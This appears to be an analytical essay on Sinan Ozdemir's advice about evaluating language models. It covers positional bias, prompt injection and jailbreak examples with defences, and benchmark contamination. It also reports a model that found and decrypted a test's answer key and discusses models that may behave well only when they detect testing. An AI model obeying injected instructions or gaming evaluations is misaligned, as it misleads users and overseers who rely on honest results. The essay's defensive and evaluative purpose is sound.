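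GPT-4 should have given a 5 to most pairs whose two ratings were identical, as the prompt instructed, but it usually favored one answer. Its most common score was 2, a clear preference for the first answer, and it gave that score nearly twice as often as the next most common, 7. Writing out a reason before the score did not prevent this.

Ozdemir calls this positional bias, and he is probably right, but his write-up does not describe swapping the answers. Two answers with the same rating can still differ in style, so if the first answers in the file came mostly from one model, GPT-4 might have favored that model's style regardless of order. Running each pair in both orders would separate these explanations. A score that stays at 2 after the swap would mean GPT-4 favored the first position, while a change from 2 to 8 would mean it favored the same answer both times. Ozdemir could have done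 this with the same number of GPT-4 calls by running half as many pairs twice.

A cheaper control is to randomise the order of the answers, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) did for every comparison it gave to GPT-4. Each system's answers then come first about half the time, so a bias towards the first answer doesn't favour either system on average. Individual verdicts are still unreliable, which matters if a developer trains a model on them. *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025) uses a judge prompt that includes an instruction not to let the order of the answers affect the judgement. Ozdemir's results are a reason not to rely on such an instruction, since he told GPT-4 to give equal answers a 5 and it mostly didn't.

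### Where the "human" scores came from

Ozdemir says that people gave the ratings in his data, and he links to a file called comparison_data_v2.json. Peng, Li and colleagues (2023) published a file with the same name, in which GPT-4 had rated answers from three models. Their paper, *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4*, describes asking GPT-4 to rate its own answers from 1 to 10 and to compare them with answers from GPT-3.5 and OPT-IML.

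The two files have the same name but may not have the same contents, because Ozdemir may have used different data or added human ratings. Anyone with both files could compare them to check.

The answer matters a lot for his main conclusion. If GPT-4 supplied the ratings, the 6% would measure how much GPT-4 disagreed with itself under two prompts, and the experiment would not show whether AI judges agree with people. The same doubt could apply to SAWYER's reward model, since Ozdemir also used this comparison data in his book. He may have been aware of a problem like this, because the book's heading for SAWYER's last training step is "Reinforcement Learning from (Estimated) Human Feedback".

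The evidence of positional bias would still hold and might even be stronger, because GPT-4 would have rated two answers as equally good and then tended to prefer the first one when it saw them together. However, Peng and colleagues list the higher-ranked answer in each pair first, so a developer who used their file in its original order would mostly be showing GPT-4 the better answer first. Ozdemir's reference scores fell on both sides of 5, so he cannot have done that throughout.

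### Agents choosing tools

Ozdemir designed his next test of positional bias much better. In November 2024 he gave agents simple requests and five tools, one of which was clearly right for each request. For example, the Python tool was right for converting 98 degrees Fahrenheit to Celsius using Python, and the spreadsheet tool was right for adding a row. He tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. For every combination of request and model, he shuffled the list of tools ten times and recorded the positions of the right tool and the tool the agent chose.

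On average, the agents chose the first tool in the list 9.51% more often than it was correct. For example, if the first tool was correct 95 times, they chose it about 104 times. They chose the later tools too rarely. OpenAI's models showed the same pattern, so it was not limited to the smaller open models.

| | Judging answers (December 2023) | Choosing tools (November 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4 | Several, from five companies |
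| Choice | Better of two answers | Right tool out of five |
| Standard for a correct choice | Ratings of uncertain origin | One obvious tool for each request |
| Control for order | No swapping described | Ten shuffles per request and model |

Shuffling isolates the effect of position because every tool sometimes appears at the top of the list. If agents were biased toward the Python tool itself, they would choose it wherever it appeared, and the extra choices would be spread across all five positions. Because the requests are clear, readers can tell when an agent chose wrongly without relying on a rating.

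The 9.51% excess amounts to only about two choices in every hundred, because with five tools in random order, each comes first about a fifth of the time. The agents must have wrongly chosen the first tool more often than that, since the figure is net of the times they missed it when it was right. Ozdemir points out that such errors can be invisible in the final answer. An agent may try the wrong tool, fail and then find the right one, so the user gets a correct answer but waits longer.

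Ozdemir attributes this to the "lost in the middle" problem, in which models tend to give more weight to the start and end of a prompt than to the middle. In his agent's prompt, the later tools sit near the middle. The experiment fits this explanation but doesn't test it, because a model might equally favour the top of any list, wherever the list appears. Moving the whole list to the end of the prompt would help to distinguish the two explanations, because the last tool should gain an advantage if models neglect the middle, while the first should keep its advantage if they favour the top of a list.

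Positional bias can also make a model treat people unequally. Rozado's hiring study found that most of the models tended to pick whichever candidate came first in the prompt. If an employer's software lists applicants alphabetically, such a model will favour people called Adams over people called Zhang, and surnames are closely linked to ethnicity. A test for stereotypes about Chinese applicants might not detect this. Shuffling the applicants several times and combining the results, much as Ozdemir did with his tools, would remove most of the advantage.

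## Prompt injection, jailbreaks and testing before release

Jailbreaks and prompt injection are deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, whereas the agents that favoured the first tool in a list did so without any outside interference.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its training or rules forbid. For example, a film chatbot trained never to reveal endings might reveal one when a user asks it to play a cinema usher who can't keep a secret. Prompt injection is text that gets an application's model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. For example, the owner of a recipe page might add a line telling AI assistants to finish with a joke about cheese. The injection works if an assistant asked to summarise the page ends its summary with the joke.

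The film fan is breaking the chatbot's rules on purpose, but the person who wanted a recipe has done nothing wrong and may be the victim. An injected instruction also doesn't have to request anything forbidden. Companies have no reason to train models to refuse cheese jokes, and an email assistant must be able to forward emails. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore helps more against jailbreaks than against injection.

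### Why injection is possible

Ozdemir explains the underlying cause in the second edition of Pearson's *Quick Start Guide*, while discussing how to write prompts that work on different models. Chat software joins the developer's general rules, called the "system prompt", and the user's requests into a single prompt with special markers between the parts, although the model seems to receive them as separate messages. Training teaches the model to give more weight to the developer's part, but this is only a learned tendency, and a web page that the assistant fetches goes into the same prompt.

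Databases had a similar weakness. Programmers largely fixed it by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. IBM's *How to prevent prompt injection attacks* describes structured queries, an attempt to do something similar for language models. In early tests, this significantly reduced the success of some injections. But the developer has to fine-tune the model on special data, the method is hard to apply to open-ended chatbots, and attackers who use several models to refine their text can still beat it.

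Models don't always follow the developer's instructions, even when nobody is attacking them. On the Super Data Science Podcast in January 2026, Ozdemir described a GPT-4.1 bot that answered questions about Airbnb's policies. Its system prompt told it always to find a relevant article before answering, but in 5% of cases it made up an answer without using the search tool. An instruction to ignore any instructions in web pages could fail in the same way, and attackers would be trying to make it fail.

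### Defences

O'Reilly's *Advanced Prompt Engineering*, a chapter of the *Quick Start Guide*, describes prompt injection as an attack in which someone manipulates the prompt given to a model. According to its table of contents, the book spends about two pages on the subject, then three on checking a model's inputs and outputs. The index has no entry for jailbreaks. Ozdemir comes closest to them when he discusses hostile personas, such as his anti-vegan store attendant, and he again points readers to output checks.

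His worked example of such a check uses natural language inference, the task of judging whether one statement follows from another. In the usual version, the developer gives a small model the chatbot's reply as the first statement and "this text is offensive" as the second. If the model finds that the second probably follows from the first, the software blocks the reply. This suits the store attendant well, but it would let the cheese joke through because the joke isn't offensive. To add a check for unwanted jokes, a developer would have to think of them in advance.

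OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, gives similar advice. According to SC Media, OWASP tells developers to filter inputs and outputs, and to define the format of a correct answer so that software can flag anything else. If a program expects only a list of ingredients, this check will catch a joke added at the end but not a false ingredient in the right format.

Developers can also train a small classifier to recognise injections. Carpentero (2026), in *$1 AI Guardrails*, recommends doing this for text that enters an application through searches and tools, using a model that, like RoBERTa, reads text but does not generate it. Ozdemir has long favoured such models. In one of his case studies, one such model with 70 million parameters classified app reviews about as well as GPT-3.5 and nearly twice as fast. But the reviewers were not trying to fool the model, so the result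 is only weak evidence of its accuracy under attack.

Attacks are also rare, which makes filtering harder. Suppose an application receives a million messages, of which 100 contain injections, and a filter catches 95% of the injections while wrongly flagging 1% of everything else. It will catch 95 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Ozdemir tells developers to ask which mistake does more harm before they do any mathematics. If false alarms do, the developer should look at precision, the share of flagged messages that are attacks, which here is under 1%. If missed attacks do, recall matters more, which is the share of attacks that the filter catches. A recipe assistant can safely miss a few attacks, but an agent that can delete files needs high recall, and its users will have to put up with more interruptions.

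Attackers can also keep trying. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou describes a public contest on Gray Swan Arena, a platform where people compete to break AI systems. Contestants attacked 50 agents from 10 leading labs and got every agent to violate its policies. They produced 60,000 violations, about one for every 25 chats. If each chat had an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 17 chats and a 98% chance in 100. Real attackers may do better because they learn from their failures. Between 15% and 50% of the attacks also worked on other models, so an attacker could develop an attack on one system and use it on another.

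Companies have since replaced many of the models in that contest, and newer ones may well resist more attacks. But in SE Radio's *Max Corbridge on Securing AI Agents* (August 2026), Corbridge, who tests such systems for a living, said that developers had given models autonomy without first solving prompt injection.

Developers can limit the damage from an attack without detecting it. Ozdemir distinguishes agents, which choose their own tools, from workflows, in which ordinary code fixes the steps. His example of a mixture of the two is OpenAI's deep research feature, which asks a follow-up question before it starts, even if the user has told it not to. He remarks that an injection could have made an agent skip that question, but OpenAI's code forces it. A recipe summariser built as a workflow might still tell the joke, but it could not send email, because its code would contain no step for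 doing so.

Ozdemir makes this point only in passing, but it is probably his most useful advice on injection. He thinks a workflow can almost always do an agent's job, though it may become too large to maintain. He chooses between them mainly by counting the conditions in the client's existing process. A sensible second criterion would be how much harm a hijacked agent could do.

### Benchmarks as a shortlist

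A developer still has to find out whether the model and its defences work. Companies advertise models with benchmark scores, and Ozdemir wants developers to use these scores to decide which models to test, not which one to buy.

His first reason is Goodhart's law. Labs compete for the top of the leaderboards, so they have an incentive to raise scores in ways that don't help customers. But Ozdemir is happy for labs to chase a score when the benchmark closely matches the task. For a financial agent, that could be a test of how well it chooses financial tools.

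A lab can also raise a score by training on the questions, deliberately or by accident. To prevent this, companies search their training data for text that shares runs of words with a benchmark question, or that an automatic comparison rates as very similar in meaning. In the experiment Ozdemir cites, researchers reworded questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, just enough to pass both checks. By his account, Llama 2, a much weaker model than GPT-4, would have beaten it if trained on the reworded questions. The researchers reported that Llama 2 reached about GPT-4's level.

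This shows that cheating would be easy, but not that any company has done it. Ozdemir suspects that most labs clean their data reasonably well, because otherwise scores would be rising even faster. This is weak evidence, since a lab could have trained its model on a tenth of the questions and gained only a few points. Outsiders cannot check whether a company has cheated while it keeps its training data private. Meta, for example, has released Llama's weights but not its training data.

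Scores also depend on how a lab asks the questions. In SuperDataScience's *LLM Benchmarks Are Lying to You (and What to Do Instead)*, recorded in 2025, Ozdemir points to the small print under many published scores, where labs disclose that they put worked examples in the prompt or told the model to reason step by step. A customer who asks a question without either may get worse results. He wants labs to explain how they obtained each score so that others can repeat the test.

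Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, is mostly about science and mathematics, with a few questions on video games. Ozdemir doubts that it helps anyone choose a model for sorting customer support tickets. He also asks whether a model that passes could look things up. IBM's *AI code security* discusses an example, Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking a test, found the answer key and decrypted it.

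Ozdemir's last piece of evidence is that GPT-4's score on a mathematics task fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. The figures come from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and colleagues, who asked GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. Their first version used only primes, and the score fell from 98% to 2%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that a model could produce this result by switching its usual guess from "prime" to "not prime", without losing any ability.

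The researchers then added an equal number of non-primes and got the figures Ozdemir quotes. A model that always answered "not prime" would score 50% on this mixture, which is very close to the June result. The researchers also found that the June version was less likely to work step by step when asked. GPT-4's behavior may therefore have changed more than its ability to do arithmetic. The March scores, which Ozdemir says turned out to be inaccurate, may have been accurate for a model that OpenAI had since replaced. His practical advice still holds, because a product that relied on the March version's behavior would have broken either way.

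### Testing the product itself

Ozdemir first asks new clients how they know their AI is working. Often they have picked the model with the best benchmark score, written a prompt and had an intern chat with it a few times. He tells them to spend about a week building their own test set. A language model can draft the questions, as long as a person checks all of them.

Ozdemir had GPT-4 write 220 questions to test a chatbot about US Social Security, ten for each help article in his sample. Five of each ten were in English, two in Spanish, two in Chinese and one in French. The search system ranked the right article first about 84% of the time. But Ozdemir could not read the 110 non-English questions, so he could not tell whether they were fair, and he warned readers to treat them with caution. A company that serves Spanish speakers would need someone who reads Spanish to check its questions.

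He also recommends asking each question 10 or 20 times, changing the order of any options and varying the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Rare failures are easy to miss without repetition. If the Airbnb bot had a 5% chance of skipping its search on any given request, testers would have a 64% chance of seeing the fault in 20 requests and would need about 60 for a 95% chance.

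Ozdemir wants developers of agents to record which tools the model chose as well as its final answer. The Airbnb bot answered without looking anything up, and an invented answer like that may happen to be correct. Software can detect the missing lookup from the record of tool use, without anyone judging the answer.

Where the answers do need judging, a developer can use an AI judge, but Ozdemir's trouble with GPT-4 as a judge is a good reason to check it first. In the 2025 SuperDataScience interview, he advises having people grade some of the answers and choosing the judge that agrees with them most, rather than the one that gives the highest scores. The host, Jon Krohn, had done this at a previous company. Staff from several teams graded a small set of outputs, a task they hated, and a language model took over the grading once its grades agreed closely with theirs. People should grade a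 new sample whenever the judge or the product changes, because the judge may no longer agree with them.

Ozdemir asks the labs for openness, but the request suits developers too. The maker of the Social Security bot, for example, could tell users that nobody had checked its answers in Chinese. Publishing known limitations takes little effort and lets users decide when to look elsewhere.

### What a passed test proves

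In 2024 Ozdemir said that developers can find out whether a model is aligned by testing and evaluating it. This is true of ordinary use, within limits. If a refund bot handles 300 randomly chosen customer requests without a failure, the developer can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of such requests.

An attacker doesn't choose requests at random, however. The same bot might fail every time on one odd phrasing that no ordinary customer would use, and the attacker only has to find it. Zou makes the same criticism of fixed security benchmarks, which run a prepared list of attacks and don't adapt when one fails. Ozdemir's book covers red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and this is much closer to what an attacker does. But a week of red-teaming without a successful attack shows only that those people didn't find one in that time.

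A model that recognises a test may behave well only during that test, and so look safer than it is. In the case that IBM discusses, Claude Opus 4.6 instead used its discovery that it was being tested to find the answers. If an older model opened a forbidden file in 40 of 100 tests and its successor did so in only 3, the newer model could be safer, or it could be better at recognising tests. Searching its written reasoning for signs of suspicion would help only partly, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

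These objections barely affect most of the ways Ozdemir uses tests. A developer can still compare two models on refund requests, or rerun the same questions after an update to see what has changed. If a bot invents policies during a test, the developer still learns that it can do so. Tests built from real customer messages are also harder to recognise than a public benchmark, and the developer can keep recording tool choices after release, when the bot is no longer being tested.

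His broader claim does not hold, at least for a model that can do serious harm, because a good score cannot show that the model will behave well when someone attacks it or when it detects no sign of monitoring. If an agent can issue refunds, the developer should also enforce a spending limit in ordinary code, which works whether or not the model detects signs of testing.
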